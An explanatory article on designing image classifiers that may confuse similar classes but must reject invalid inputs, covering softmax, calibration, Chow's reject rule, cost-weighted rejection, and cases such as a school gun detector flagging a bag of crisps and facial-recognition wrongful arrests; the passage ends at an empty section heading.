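# Classifiers that may confuse similar classes but must reject invalid inputs

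## Two kinds of classifier error and the option to reject

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. It might sort handwritten marks into the ten digits, or emails into spam and not spam. Developers usually build one by machine learning. They collect examples, label each with the right class, and adjust the program until its answers mostly match the labels. The program then classifies inputs that nobody has labelled, and some of its mistakes on them do far more harm than others.

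Suppose a classifier labels photographs of vehicles as "sports car", "sedan" or "truck". It labels a sports car "sedan" and a sedan "truck". Then a user uploads a photograph of a sofa by mistake, and the classifier labels it "sports car".

The two vehicle photographs are *valid inputs* because they belong to classes that the developers built the classifier to tell apart. The sofa belongs to none of these classes, so it is an *invalid input*, as are random noise and unknown kinds of object such as a helicopter. For many purposes, the difference between a sports car and a sedan matters little. The two then form a *class group*, a set of classes whose confusion with one another does little harm to the application. Calling the sports car a sedan is a *within-group confusion*, and calling the sedan a truck is a *cross-group error*. Giving the sofa any class label is a *false acceptance*. An insurer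 that charges more for sports cars would group the classes differently, but the sofa would still be invalid.

Researchers discuss *out-of-distribution* (OOD) inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, more often than invalid ones. Most invalid inputs are OOD, but many OOD inputs are valid. For example, if every training photograph shows a clean car in daylight, a photograph of a snow-covered sedan is OOD but valid, because it still shows a sedan.

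### Softmax and the forced answer

Most neural-network classifiers compute a score for each class and then convert the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax. A score can be any number, and a higher one counts in favour of its class. Softmax raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, which makes every result positive, and divides each result by the sum of them all, which makes the results add up to one. For a class k with score s_k, among three classes:

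p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + exp(s_3)]

The classifier returns the class with the largest probability. With invented scores for a sports car and for the sofa, the arithmetic runs as follows (probabilities rounded):

| Class | Sports car: score | exp(score) | Probability | Sofa: score | exp(score) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 | −5 | 0.00674 | 0.705 |
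| Sedan | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 | −6 | 0.00248 | 0.259 |
| Truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 | −8 | 0.00034 | 0.035 |

The two photographs have identical probabilities, although every score for the sofa is far lower. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Subtracting 8 from all three multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, which cancels. The probabilities therefore lose any information the low scores might have carried about how badly the sofa fits vehicles in general.

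A different formula would not solve this problem as long as the probabilities must sum to one over sports car, sedan and truck, because that assumes one of the three is right. The largest probability can never fall below one third, and the program returns an answer even when all three are equal. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates the problem with a simple classifier that learned only the digits 0 and 6 and so labels a 9 as a 6. Training divides the whole space of possible inputs among the known classes, as Roos (2020) also notes in *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces*, so the 9 has to fall in the region for either 0 or 6.

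Dropping the requirement that class probabilities sum to one helps only partly. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) replaced the softmax of a digit-reading network with a separate yes-or-no output for each digit. The share of pure-noise images that received some digit with probability above one half fell from 98% to 68%.

### Confidence and calibration

A classifier's *confidence* is the probability it assigns to its chosen label, assuming that the input is valid. For both photographs in the table, it is 0.705. This means that *if* the photograph shows a sports car, a sedan or a truck, there is a 70.5% chance that it shows a sports car. The sofa is none of these, so the confidence for its photograph is uninformative. To get the probability that a label is right without assuming a valid input, one would have to multiply the confidence by the probability that the input is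 valid, which softmax does not estimate.

Even for valid inputs, confidence is only useful if it matches how often the classifier is right. A classifier whose confidence does this is *calibrated*. Out of 1,000 vehicle photographs that it labels with confidence near 0.7, about 700 should carry the right label. Training does not guarantee calibration. Halving the sports car's scores to 1.5, 1 and 0 leaves the label unchanged but lowers the confidence from 0.705 to 0.55, so a classifier can choose good labels and still attach the wrong confidence. Denker and LeCun, in *Transforming Neural-Net Output Levels to Probability Distributions*, recommended collecting statistics on the trained network. They ran their digit reader on a calibration set of labelled images, separate from the training and final test images, and recorded where the outputs fell for each true digit. The probability that a new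 image is a 3 then depends on how densely the calibration points for 3 cluster around the new image's output. In their plots, the zeros and ones form distinct clusters with a small doubtful region, while 3 and 5 are much harder to separate.

Statistics of this kind hold for inputs like those in the calibration set. A vehicle classifier that is perfectly calibrated on vehicles can still give the sofa a confidence of 0.705. Rescaling its scores does not separate the sofa from the sports car. Halving the scores, for example, lowers the confidence for both to 0.55.

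### Ambiguity and novelty

To avoid forcing a label onto every input, a classifier can be allowed to *reject* some. The system returns no class label for a rejected input, and instead discards it or passes it to a person or another system. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, describes such a system as a predictor, which picks a label, joined to a rejector, which determines whether the system outputs it. Rejection has a drawback even when it works well, because each valid input that the system rejects lowers its *coverage*, the share of valid inputs that receive a label.

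*Ambiguity rejection* deals with inputs that lie between known classes. Suppose a classifier scores a photo of a sports car, taken head-on at dusk, 1.9 for sports car, 2 for sedan and −1 for truck. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.46, 0.51 and 0.03, so the classifier narrowly picks "sedan". More training photos may not help because, as Hendrickx and colleagues explain, the classes may overlap in the information available (some sports cars and sedans look the same from the front in bad light), or the model may be too simple for the true boundary, as when a straight line has to separate classes with a curved border. Instead of rejecting the photo, the classifier could return a *coarse label*, which names a group of classes, such as "car", without choosing a class within it. The two car classes together hold 0.97 of the probability.

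*Novelty rejection* rejects inputs that resemble nothing in the training data, such as the sofa. The survey also attributes such inputs to broken sensors, gradual change in the world that produces the inputs, and people who construct inputs to mislead the classifier. But resemblance to the training data is only a proxy for validity. A strict novelty rejector would reject the sedan under snow, which is a valid input, and reduce coverage needlessly. A designer would prefer a *validity score*, a number that is high for valid inputs, even unfamiliar ones, and low for invalid inputs.

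Softmax probabilities help detect ambiguity because they compare the known classes with each other. Detecting novelty requires measuring how well the input fits any known class at all, which is the information that cancelled out in the table. A rule that rejects inputs whenever confidence falls below 0.6 would therefore reject the sports car at dusk and label the sofa. This is the opposite of what an application needs if it can tolerate confusing a sports car with a sedan but must reject sofas.

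The same inversion occurs in real networks. In *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, Bendale and Boult show a genuine photograph that received a probability of 0.57 for its correct class and an artificial image that received 0.98 for the same class, though no person would put it there. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that the inversion happens but not how often. In the same illustration, ordinary photographs of unknown objects received 0.25 or less, low enough for a confidence threshold to reject. But that network chose among 1,000 classes, so its confidence could fall much lower than that of a classifier with three.

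In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) found that correctly classified inputs tend to have higher confidence than either misclassified or out-of-distribution ones, and proposed confidence as a simple baseline for detecting both. Bendale and Boult accept that a confidence threshold helps somewhat, but say that only a small fraction of unknown inputs get the low probabilities one would hope for. They describe the method as "rejecting uncertain predictions, rather than rejecting unknown classes". The two findings are compatible, because invalid inputs can tend to have lower confidence even if many of them still get confident labels. Confidence is probably best regarded as a weak validity score. A low value also does not distinguish an ambiguous sedan from an input that is not a vehicle at all, and a designer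 may want to handle those two very differently.

A novelty test also cannot replace a confidence test. The sports car at dusk closely resembles other cars in the training data, so a rejector that checks only for novelty would accept it. Hendrickx and colleagues note that a rejector that runs as a separate filter, without access to the predictor's output, is typically used only to detect novelty.

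The hardest inputs are those close to the boundary between valid and invalid. A delivery van belongs to none of the three classes, but it shares wheels, windows and a windscreen with all of them, so a test of resemblance may well accept it. Bendale and Boult expect the same problem when a network that has learned some kinds of shark is shown an unknown kind. They conclude that a system needs a threshold on uncertainty as well as a direct estimate of whether the class is unknown.

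### The reject option since 1957

Rejection was first used in classification to handle ambiguous inputs. Chow (1957), in *An Optimum Character Recognition System Using Decision Functions*, treated character recognition as a statistical decision. He added an option to reject and looked for the design with the lowest expected loss or, alternatively, the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate. VisionBib's computer vision bibliography, in *General Character Recognition Issues*, credits this paper with introducing rejection in classification. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, then described the best possible rejection rule and a general relation between error and rejection rates.

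By the late 1980s neural networks were reading handwriting, and their designers used the same trade-off. *Neural Network Recognizer for Hand-Written Zip Code Digits* (Denker, Gardner and colleagues, 1988) describes a reader for digits from US mail that rejected a small percentage as unclassifiable and made very few errors on the rest. In *Recognizing Hand-Printed Letters and Digits* (Martin and Pittman, 1989), the networks typically made errors on 4–5% of characters when they had to answer every time, and on 1–2% when they could reject a tenth. On 1,000 characters, that means 100 rejections to remove between 20 and 40 errors, so the network would have read most of the rejected characters correctly.

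A machine that reads handwriting also meets marks that are not characters, such as smudges, stray strokes, and halves of two digits that an earlier step cut in the wrong place. Comparing the ten digits with each other does not help with these. Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, included rubbish images in the training. Tsumura, Itoh and Ichioka (1994), in *Artificial Neural Network That Can Say "Unknown"*, described a network that draws the smallest boundary enclosing the training examples attached to each of its final units, and uses that boundary to reject strange patterns. They tried it on digits from X-ray films. Their method needs no examples of rubbish, while the 1993 approach depends on the designer collecting the right ones.

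That dependence is a serious weakness. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* describes a network that learned to handle random noise without error, and without performing worse on clean digits. The network still failed when the experimenters altered the noise with one small step calculated to move it towards a class.

Research on *open-set recognition*, which Scheirer and colleagues began in 2013, assumes that a classifier in use will receive inputs from classes absent from its training. In the older setting, closed-set recognition, the developers know every class in advance. Bendale and Boult point out that a developer can add an "other" class for the uninteresting things that come to mind, but cannot train on every possible unknown object. Scheirer and colleagues therefore defined a risk of labelling anything far from the known training examples, but left open how to measure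 "far". Bendale and Boult measure it as the distance between an input's class scores just before softmax and the average scores of correctly classified training examples. They then use that distance to move some of the probability from the known classes to an additional "unknown" outcome.

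## Deciding which errors an application can bear

A wrong label does harm only if it changes what people or machines do. *An Investigation of Bounded Misclassification for Operational Security of Deep Neural Networks* (Sengupta, Dudley and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines two classes as similar for an application if its decision stays the same whichever of them the classifier returns. A military drone that mistakes a school bus for a cab still ignores it as a target, but it might not if it mistook the bus for a tank. A self-driving car that stops for both dogs and cats can safely confuse them with each other, but not with a beer bottle, because it doesn't stop for bottles.

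Grouping classes by appearance can give quite different groups from grouping them by the consequences of confusing them. A handwritten 1 looks more like a 7 than a 2, but a cash machine that reads the 1 on a $100 cheque as a 7 overpays by $600, while one that reads it as a 2 overpays by only $100. For this application, Sengupta and colleagues therefore score pairs of digits from 0 to 1 by how close they are in value, so that 1 and 2 score 0.875 and 1 and 9 score 0.125. This measure is still rough, because it ignores whether the digit stands for hundreds or for single dollars. It also gives the same score to reading 1 as 9, which costs the bank money, and reading 9 as 1, which costs the customer money.

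Similarity of meaning is a third candidate, and WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, already records it. ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels that researchers use to compare classifiers, takes its labels from WordNet. A standard measure of the similarity between two words is 1/(1 + the number of steps between them in WordNet). A golden retriever scores 0.333 with a Labrador, 0.111 with a cat and 0.0625 with a beer bottle. The self-driving car should take the same action for a dog and a cat, so they should score close to 1, not 0.111. A city that bans certain breeds of dog has the opposite problem, because it needs to tell apart breeds that WordNet places close together.

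A designer can use such a hierarchy as a first draft and correct it wherever the actions differ. *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2020) uses WordNet to sort ImageNet's labels into 11 groups, one of which holds 68 kinds of vehicle. The paper also mentions a division of a scene dataset's 365 labels into 60 private and 305 non-private ones. An application needs a grouping like the second, which starts from a purpose.

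### A gun detector and a bag of crisps

On 20 October 2025, Omnilert's software, which searches school camera footage for guns, raised a false alert at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, about Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student who had been eating Doritos with friends after football practice. Confusing a pistol with a rifle would have done no harm, since either should bring the police. All kinds of firearm therefore form one class group, and anything else in a student's hand is an invalid input.

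Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025) gives the timeline. The alert went out at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. The students' lawsuit, as described in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), alleges that eight officers, several with guns drawn, handcuffed and searched Allen and three friends.

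According to The Baltimore Banner, the state's inspector general for education later concluded that the position and angle of Allen's hand, not just the bag, had set off the alert. The principal had opened the video on a phone and enlarged the image, which can hide the cancellation message.

Omnilert's own reviewers checked this alert and passed it on because they also saw a gun, and it led to a search at gunpoint. A company spokesman told The Baltimore Banner that the object still looked like a gun to most people, though Allen, whom police showed the image, said it looked like a bag of chips. Human review also failed at a Florida middle school, which went into lockdown over a clarinet even though the supplier, ZeroEyes, has analysts confirm each detection before it notifies anyone (Jacobs, *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet*). Reviewers can't be assumed to catch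 the classifier's errors at a fixed rate, because the objects that fool the software are often those that look most like guns, which are also the hardest for a person to tell apart from guns.

False acceptances were common in Baltimore County, though their rate is disputed. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, reports the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. If both figures describe the same period, about 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects reached the schools and fewer than four needed police. The students' lawyers describe the second figure as a false-positive rate above 99%. Matthews points out that this overstates the rate, because some alerts concerned replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Strictly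 speaking, a replica is an invalid input, but a school may still want to know about it.

Most of these alerts ended without incident, so the typical false acceptance did little harm, and the average harm depends heavily on a few bad cases. The harm also depends on how people handle the alerts. Charles County, another Maryland district with the same product, sends alerts only to its security team, which reviews them before involving the police.

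### Face searches for someone who is not in the database

Police use face-search software to compare a photograph of a suspect with a database of known people. Each person in the database is in effect a class. If the suspect is not in the database, the photograph is an invalid input and every name the software returns is wrong. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which tests such software, therefore separately measures how often a search for an absent person returns a candidate above the threshold and how often the software misses someone who is present. A system that always lists its best candidates, with no threshold, returns innocent people whenever the suspect is not in the database.

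The arrest of Jason Killinger in Reno in 2023 fits this description closely. A casino's facial recognition system matched him to a man on its list of banned visitors, though Killinger himself was not on the list. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the software reportedly rated the match 100 percent certain, and an officer arrested him although he carried several identity documents in a name other than the banned man's.

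Face search has no groups of classes in which confusion does little harm. In Florida, software flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car in Jacksonville. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 86 days in custody before prosecutors dropped the charges, and lost his job and his house, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Robert Dillon was arrested after his name came up in a list of possible matches to grainy footage from a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. The lead investigator treated the result as a near-certain identification, Dillon's lawyers argue in the complaint quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*. These two arrests could be false acceptances or confusions between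 two people in the database, depending on whether the real culprits had photographs there, but the harm to the arrested man is the same either way.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents Dillon, counts at least 15 people arrested since 2019 because of wrong face-search results. Its lawyers also explain that having a witness check the match does not help much. The software picks an innocent person because they look like the culprit, so a witness who sees that person's photograph in a line-up is likely to choose it too. The line-up therefore partly repeats the software's error, even though it looks like independent evidence.

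Not every wrongful arrest that involves a face search belongs in such a count. Angela Lipps spent about six months in custody over bank thefts in North Dakota, and *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) describes the case as a false match. But Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that the police had searched with the photograph on a fake identity card that the thief used. The photograph may have been of Lipps, in which case the software matched it correctly and the police were wrong to assume that the person on the card was the person at the bank.

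### Applications with other tolerances

If an app names wild mushrooms for people who want to eat them, confusing similar species can kill, because the death cap resembles some edible mushrooms. Labelling a photograph of a sofa "chanterelle" is harmless. This is close to the reverse of the gun detector's tolerance, except that a poisonous species the app has never learned is also an invalid input, and accepting it may be fatal. The designer therefore has to work out which invalid inputs will actually arrive and what the user would do with each.

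Confusing similar classes is also harmful when the classifier reads speed-limit signs. A car that reads 30 as 80 may drive dangerously fast, and one that reads 80 as 30 may brake in front of faster traffic. Rejecting an unclear sign does little harm if the car can take the limit from a map. On a toll road that charges by the number of axles, confusing a sports car with a sedan doesn't change the bill, but confusing a two-axle lorry with a three-axle one does. Classifying a picture of an empty lane as a truck costs the operator little, since there is no number plate to charge.

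In some applications, the most harmful error is rejecting a valid input. A gun detector that makes this error raises no alert about a real gun. Omnilert's software was running at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 when a student shot and killed another student, and it raised no alert. The company told Undark that the gun was never in view of the cameras running detection (*As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, 2026). If so, no change to the classifier would have helped, but the case still illustrates the harm that can follow when a gun goes undetected.

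A self-driving car cannot simply discard an object in the road, because it must still either stop or drive on. Sengupta and colleagues imagine a car that meets a kangaroo, which its classifier has never learned. The car stops if the classifier labels the kangaroo a rabbit or a human, but drives on if the label is "bottle". Here a false acceptance can be harmless if the wrong label leads to the right action.

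### Costs for the vehicle classifier

Suppose the vehicle classifier from the previous section works for a website that sells used vehicles. A seller uploads a photo, and the label determines where the ad appears. If the classifier rejects the photo, the site asks for another. The values for the harm each error does are invented, with the harm of listing a car as a truck set to 1.

| Input | What the classifier does | Cost | Consequence on the website |
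|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Gives the correct label | 0 | The right buyers see the advertisement |
| Valid | Calls a sports car a sedan, or the reverse | 0.1 | Car buyers still see it, but some filter it out |
| Valid | Calls a car a truck, or the reverse | 1 | The wrong buyers see it, and the seller has to list it again |
| Valid | Rejects | 0.3 | Some sellers give up instead of taking another photograph |
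| Invalid | Gives any class label | 5 | The site publishes a bogus advertisement and has to deal with complaints and refunds |
| Invalid | Rejects | 0 | The seller has to replace the photograph, as intended |

Some of these entries are simplified. Listing a truck as a car may do more harm than the reverse, and a photograph of a motorcycle probably does less harm than an obscene one. The last row is zero only because the site's request is automatic. If an employee had to look at every rejected photograph, rejecting a sofa would have a cost too.

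### Finding the figures

Designers rarely have a table like this to start with. Sengupta and colleagues suggest asking ordinary people in simple cases, such as whether a driver would stop for a cat as well as for a dog, and experts in harder ones. They worry that this is too expensive when there are many classes, so they use WordNet instead. But a designer can avoid most of the work by first writing down the action that follows from each label. With 1,000 labels and five actions, only the confusions that change the action need to be rated carefully, and many of those will have the same rating.

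One can estimate the cost of an error by following a single example until its effects end, noting who first sees the bogus advertisement, how long it stays up, and what it costs to put right. The estimate is usually an average over quite different outcomes. For example, if 95 of 100 bogus advertisements each lead to one complaint that costs 1, and the other five each lead to a dispute that costs 81, the average cost is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 81 = 5. Someone who had seen only the complaints would have estimated it at 1.

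People often find it easier to compare errors than to assign each one a number. One might ask the website's manager how many honest sellers she would trouble for a second photograph to keep out one bogus advertisement. The table's values imply about 17 (5 / 0.3 = 16.7). If she says 50, then either 5 is too low or 0.3 is too high. The values also imply that she would accept about ten confusions between sports cars and sedans to avoid listing one car as a truck. If her answers remain inconsistent, it is better to use a range, such as 3 to 10 for a false acceptance, and check whether the choice of design changes within it.

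A designer's estimate of the harm an error causes depends on whom the designer asks. After the Kenwood search, spokespersons for Omnilert and the school district said the technology had worked as intended. Allen went into therapy and now avoids the benches where the police seized him. A designer who asked only the system's buyer and seller would probably have missed most of that harm.

Deciding which errors an application can bear requires knowing the expected share of invalid inputs as well as how much harm each error does. Developers can estimate this share directly by sorting a random sample of users' inputs by hand. If 10 of 500 photographs are invalid, the estimate is 2%, and the true share is probably between about 1% and 4%. The sample has to come from real use because developers usually remove invalid photographs, such as those of sofas, from training and test sets. The share can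 also change, for instance if sellers hear that the site is popular and start uploading photographs of boats.

For the website, 2% is a reasonable guess. A gun detector is at the other extreme, because almost nothing its cameras record is a gun. Baltimore County has connected more than 7,000 cameras to such a detector, so even one false alert per camera per year would produce about 19 a day.

### Counting errors by their cost

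The usual measure of a classifier is accuracy, the share of test inputs it labels correctly, which counts every wrong label equally. Sengupta and colleagues propose *bounded misclassification* as an alternative. Every pair of classes gets a similarity between 0 and 1, the designer chooses a bound, and the classifier may return a wrong class only if that class's similarity to the right one is at least the bound. In the vehicle example, one could define similarity as 1 minus the penalty for confusing the two classes, which gives 0.9 for sports car and sedan and 0 for car and truck. A bound of 0.5 would then permit only the first confusion.

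They also tried to train a network to respect such a bound. Ordinary training penalises the network by −log p, where p is the probability it gives to the right class, so that a low p brings a high penalty. Their version adds the same penalty for every class within the bound. For a photograph of a sports car it becomes:

penalty = −log p(sports car) − log p(sedan)

This is smallest when each of the two has a probability of one half. The formula discourages the network from predicting "truck", but it does not favour the right kind of car.

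The results on handwritten digits were mixed. As the bound rose from 0.3 to 0.8, the errors moved closer to the right digit and accuracy fell slightly. With random noise added to the images, the new network was right only 17.5% of the time, against 40.77% for an ordinary one. On images altered to deceive, it did better than the ordinary network, with 13.79% against 1.79%, but both figures are very poor. It also produced a cluster of wrong 3s and 8s on these images that broke the bound. Sengupta and colleagues could not explain the cluster, and they call their results preliminary. The idea seems more useful for grading errors than for training. It also needs an addition to cover invalid inputs, because a sofa has no right class to which "sedan" could be more or less similar.

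Grading errors this way can change how serious an attack looks. In research on adversarial examples, which are images with changes calculated to make a classifier err, an attack often counts as a success if it produces any wrong label. Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) examined which wrong labels attacks produced in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*. They took 19,025 photographs that seven networks all classified correctly and altered them with two standard attacks, each time using one network to calculate the changes. They collected 289,244 altered images that also fooled another network.

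In about 71% of these cases, the wrong label was among the fooled network's top five for the original photograph. Of the altered dog pictures, 84.6% still received a canine label. Canines make up 130 of the 1,000 classes, so a wrong label picked at random would have been a canine only 13% of the time. For cats and their relatives, which make up 13 classes, the figure was 51.3%, compared with about 1% by chance.

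An application that treats all dogs alike could therefore disregard most of the "successes" on dog pictures. The result is less reassuring for the vehicle classifier, because Ozbulak and colleagues found lower rates for man-made objects than for living things, and WordNet's groups may not match the application's. The attacks also weren't designed to push images out of their group. Shamsabadi and colleagues built an attack that does this, which matters if people try to deceive the classifier deliberately. Every photograph in the study was valid before the attack, so the 71% figure doesn't apply to invalid inputs such as sofas.

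A test report should therefore list within-group confusions, cross-group errors, rejected valid inputs and false acceptances separately, and then weight them by cost. Here are two invented classifiers on 1,000 photographs, of which 20 are invalid:

| Outcome | Cost each | Classifier A: number | Classifier A: cost | Classifier B: number | Classifier B: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sports car and sedan confused | 0.1 | 30 | 3 | 100 | 10 |
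| Car and truck confused | 1 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Valid input rejected | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 12 |
| Invalid input accepted | 5 | 20 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Total | | | 123 | | 57 |

Classifier A labels 94.9% of the valid photographs correctly and B only 84.7%, but the total penalty for B's errors is less than half of A's. B's penalty is 9 higher on the valid photographs, but it accepts 15 fewer invalid ones, which lowers its penalty by 75. If fewer than about one in 400 photographs were invalid, and both classifiers kept the same error rates, A would have the lower total penalty.

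## Turning the costs into a rule for answering or rejecting

Once each outcome has a cost, the designer can have the classifier label a photograph if doing so has a lower average cost than rejecting it, and reject it otherwise. Most of the work is in estimating the average cost of labeling, because it depends on probabilities that nobody knows exactly.

### Chow's rule

In the simplest case, every input is valid and every wrong label does the same harm. Let a wrong label cost 1, a right label 0 and a rejection ε (the Greek letter epsilon). If the most probable label has probability p_max, the classifier that returns it is wrong with probability 1 − p_max, so its expected cost is also 1 − p_max. Any less probable label would cost more. Rejecting costs ε for certain, which gives the rule:

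reject if 1 − p_max > ε

This is *Chow's rule*. The costs determine the threshold, so the designer doesn't have to guess it. With the website's rejection cost of 0.3, the rule rejects every photograph whose confidence is below 0.7. Chow had treated the problem more generally in his 1957 paper, with weights for the various types of error, for rejection and for correct recognition.

If the rejection cost is high enough, the rule never rejects. With three classes, p_max is at least one third, so this happens at a rejection cost of two thirds or more. With two classes the limit is one half, and *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) states the rule for rejection costs between 0 and 0.5.

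Chow also showed in 1970 that one can calculate the error rate from the rejection rates. Suppose the designer lowers ε from 0.30 to 0.29. The classifier now also rejects the photographs whose chance of error lies between 29% and 30%, so every 100 additional rejections remove 29 or 30 errors. Adding up such steps gives the error rate at any threshold without checking any labels, provided that the probabilities are right. About 70 of those 100 photographs would have received the correct label, so even a classifier that follows the best possible rule rejects many inputs it would have got right.

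### Different costs for different confusions

On the website, confusing a sports car with a sedan costs 0.1 and confusing either with a truck costs 1. The expected cost of a label is then a weighted sum. For each class the photograph might belong to, one multiplies the probability of that class by the cost of giving this label to a member of it, and adds up the results. For "sports car":

expected cost = 0 × p(sports car) + 0.1 × p(sedan) + 1 × p(truck)

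Let r(x) be the lowest expected cost that any label achieves for an input x. The classifier should return the label that achieves this cost unless r(x) > ε, in which case it should reject the input. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the rule in this form for any table of costs and traces it to Chow's 1970 paper. When all errors cost 1, r(x) equals 1 − p_max and the rule becomes Chow's.

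Take two photographs that certainly show vehicles for sale. For photograph A, the classifier estimates 0.52 for sports car, 0.46 for sedan and 0.02 for truck. The expected costs of the three labels are:

- "sports car": 0.1 × 0.46 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.066
- "sedan": 0.1 × 0.52 + 1 × 0.02 = 0.072
- "truck": 1 × 0.52 + 1 × 0.46 = 0.98

The lowest expected cost is 0.066, below the rejection cost of 0.3, so the classifier should answer "sports car". Under Chow's rule with equal costs, the expected cost would be 0.48 and the classifier would reject the input.

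Photograph B has the same confidence, but the main alternative to sports car is now truck. Its probabilities are 0.52 for sports car, 0.02 for sedan and 0.46 for truck. Answering "sports car" now has an expected cost of 0.1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.46 = 0.462, and the other two labels have higher expected costs. Rejecting has a lower expected cost than any of the three, so the system should ask the seller for another photograph.

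With these costs, doubt between the two kinds of car is never enough reason to reject. If the classifier has ruled out a truck and is evenly split between the cars, naming either one has an expected cost of only 0.05. The decision therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of a truck. The classifier should name a car when that probability is below about 0.26, reject when it is between 0.3 and 0.7, and answer "truck" when it is above 0.7. Between 0.26 and 0.3, whether it should name a car or reject also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the two cars.

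The most probable label does not always have the lowest expected cost. If the probabilities are 0.35 for sports car, 0.25 for sedan and 0.40 for truck, "truck" is the most probable label but has an expected cost of 0.60, while "sports car" has an expected cost of 0.425. A classifier that had to answer should choose "sports car", because the two car classes together are more probable than truck. On the website, this conflict never affects a published label, because rejecting has a lower expected cost than either answer whenever the most probable label and the lowest-cost label differ. If a rejection cost 0.5, the classifier would publish "sports car" in this example.

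### Adding invalid inputs

Photograph C gets 0.97 for sports car, 0.02 for sedan and 0.01 for truck. If it is valid, answering "sports car" costs only 0.1 × 0.02 + 1 × 0.01 = 0.012. But suppose that it may be a close-up of a toy car, which belongs to none of the classes, and that the chance of this is 20%. A false acceptance costs 5, and correctly rejecting an invalid photograph costs nothing, so:

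- answering costs 0.8 × 0.012 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.01
- rejecting costs 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.24

The classifier should reject C, although it would be right about four times out of five.

To find the point at which answering becomes worthwhile, let q be the chance that C is invalid and set the two costs equal:

(1 − q) × 0.012 + q × 5 = (1 − q) × 0.3

This gives q = 0.288 / 5.288, or about 5.4%. The classifier should answer only if the chance of an invalid input is lower than that. For photograph A the limit is about 4.5%, because its label has a higher expected cost. Even if the classifier were certain which vehicle a valid photograph showed, it should not answer when the chance of an invalid input exceeds 5.7%.

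The chance q depends on how common invalid inputs are overall and on how much this input resembles them. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that treats these two factors separately. They give out-of-distribution inputs a special label outside the known classes, so those inputs count as invalid here.

Let π be the share of invalid inputs among everything that arrives. Let v(x) be the density of valid inputs at x, which is high where valid inputs are common, and let u(x) be the density of invalid inputs there. Inputs like x then arrive as valid ones in proportion to (1 − π) × v(x) and as invalid ones in proportion to π × u(x). If C is the cost of a false acceptance and a correct rejection is free, the two options cost, in the same proportion:

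- answering: (1 − π) × v(x) × r(x) + π × u(x) × C
- rejecting: (1 − π) × v(x) × ε

Dividing both by (1 − π) × v(x), and writing g(x) for the ratio u(x)/v(x), gives the rule:

answer only if r(x) + C × π/(1 − π) × g(x) ≤ ε

If correctly rejecting an invalid input also has a cost, C becomes the cost of a false acceptance minus that cost. Franc and colleagues write ε as ε1 and C as ε2 − ε3. The classifier rejects any x where valid inputs never occur, because v(x) is zero there and g(x) counts as infinite.

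The ratio g(x) measures how much more common inputs like x are among invalid inputs than among valid ones. Suppose the website receives 200,000 photographs, of which 4,000 (2%) are invalid. If 196 valid photographs and 49 invalid ones look like C, they make up 0.1% of the valid photographs and 1.225% of the invalid ones, so g is 12.25. The chance that a photograph like C is invalid is 49/245, or 20%. The left side of the rule is then 0.012 + 5 × (0.02/0.98) × 12.25 = 1.262, far above 0.3.

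C would qualify for a label only if g were below about 2.8. If the share of invalid inputs rose from 2% to 10%, the limit would fall to about 0.5 for the same photograph and costs. A classifier that was set up well can therefore start accepting too many inputs if its users begin sending a larger share of invalid ones.

*Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of the same form for equal error costs and shows how two older rules follow from it. If false acceptances have zero cost, the term with g(x) disappears, leaving Chow's rule. If mistakes between classes don't matter, the classifier should reject whenever g(x) exceeds a fixed value.

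Because the rule adds its two terms, two moderate risks can together justify rejecting an input, even if each is within its own limit. Suppose a designer accepted every photograph with r(x) up to 0.3 and a chance of being invalid up to 5.7%. A photograph with r(x) = 0.25 and a 5% chance of being invalid would pass both checks, but the expected cost of answering would be 0.95 × 0.25 + 0.05 × 5 = 0.49, compared with 0.95 × 0.3 = 0.29 for rejecting.

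### Where a single confidence threshold goes wrong

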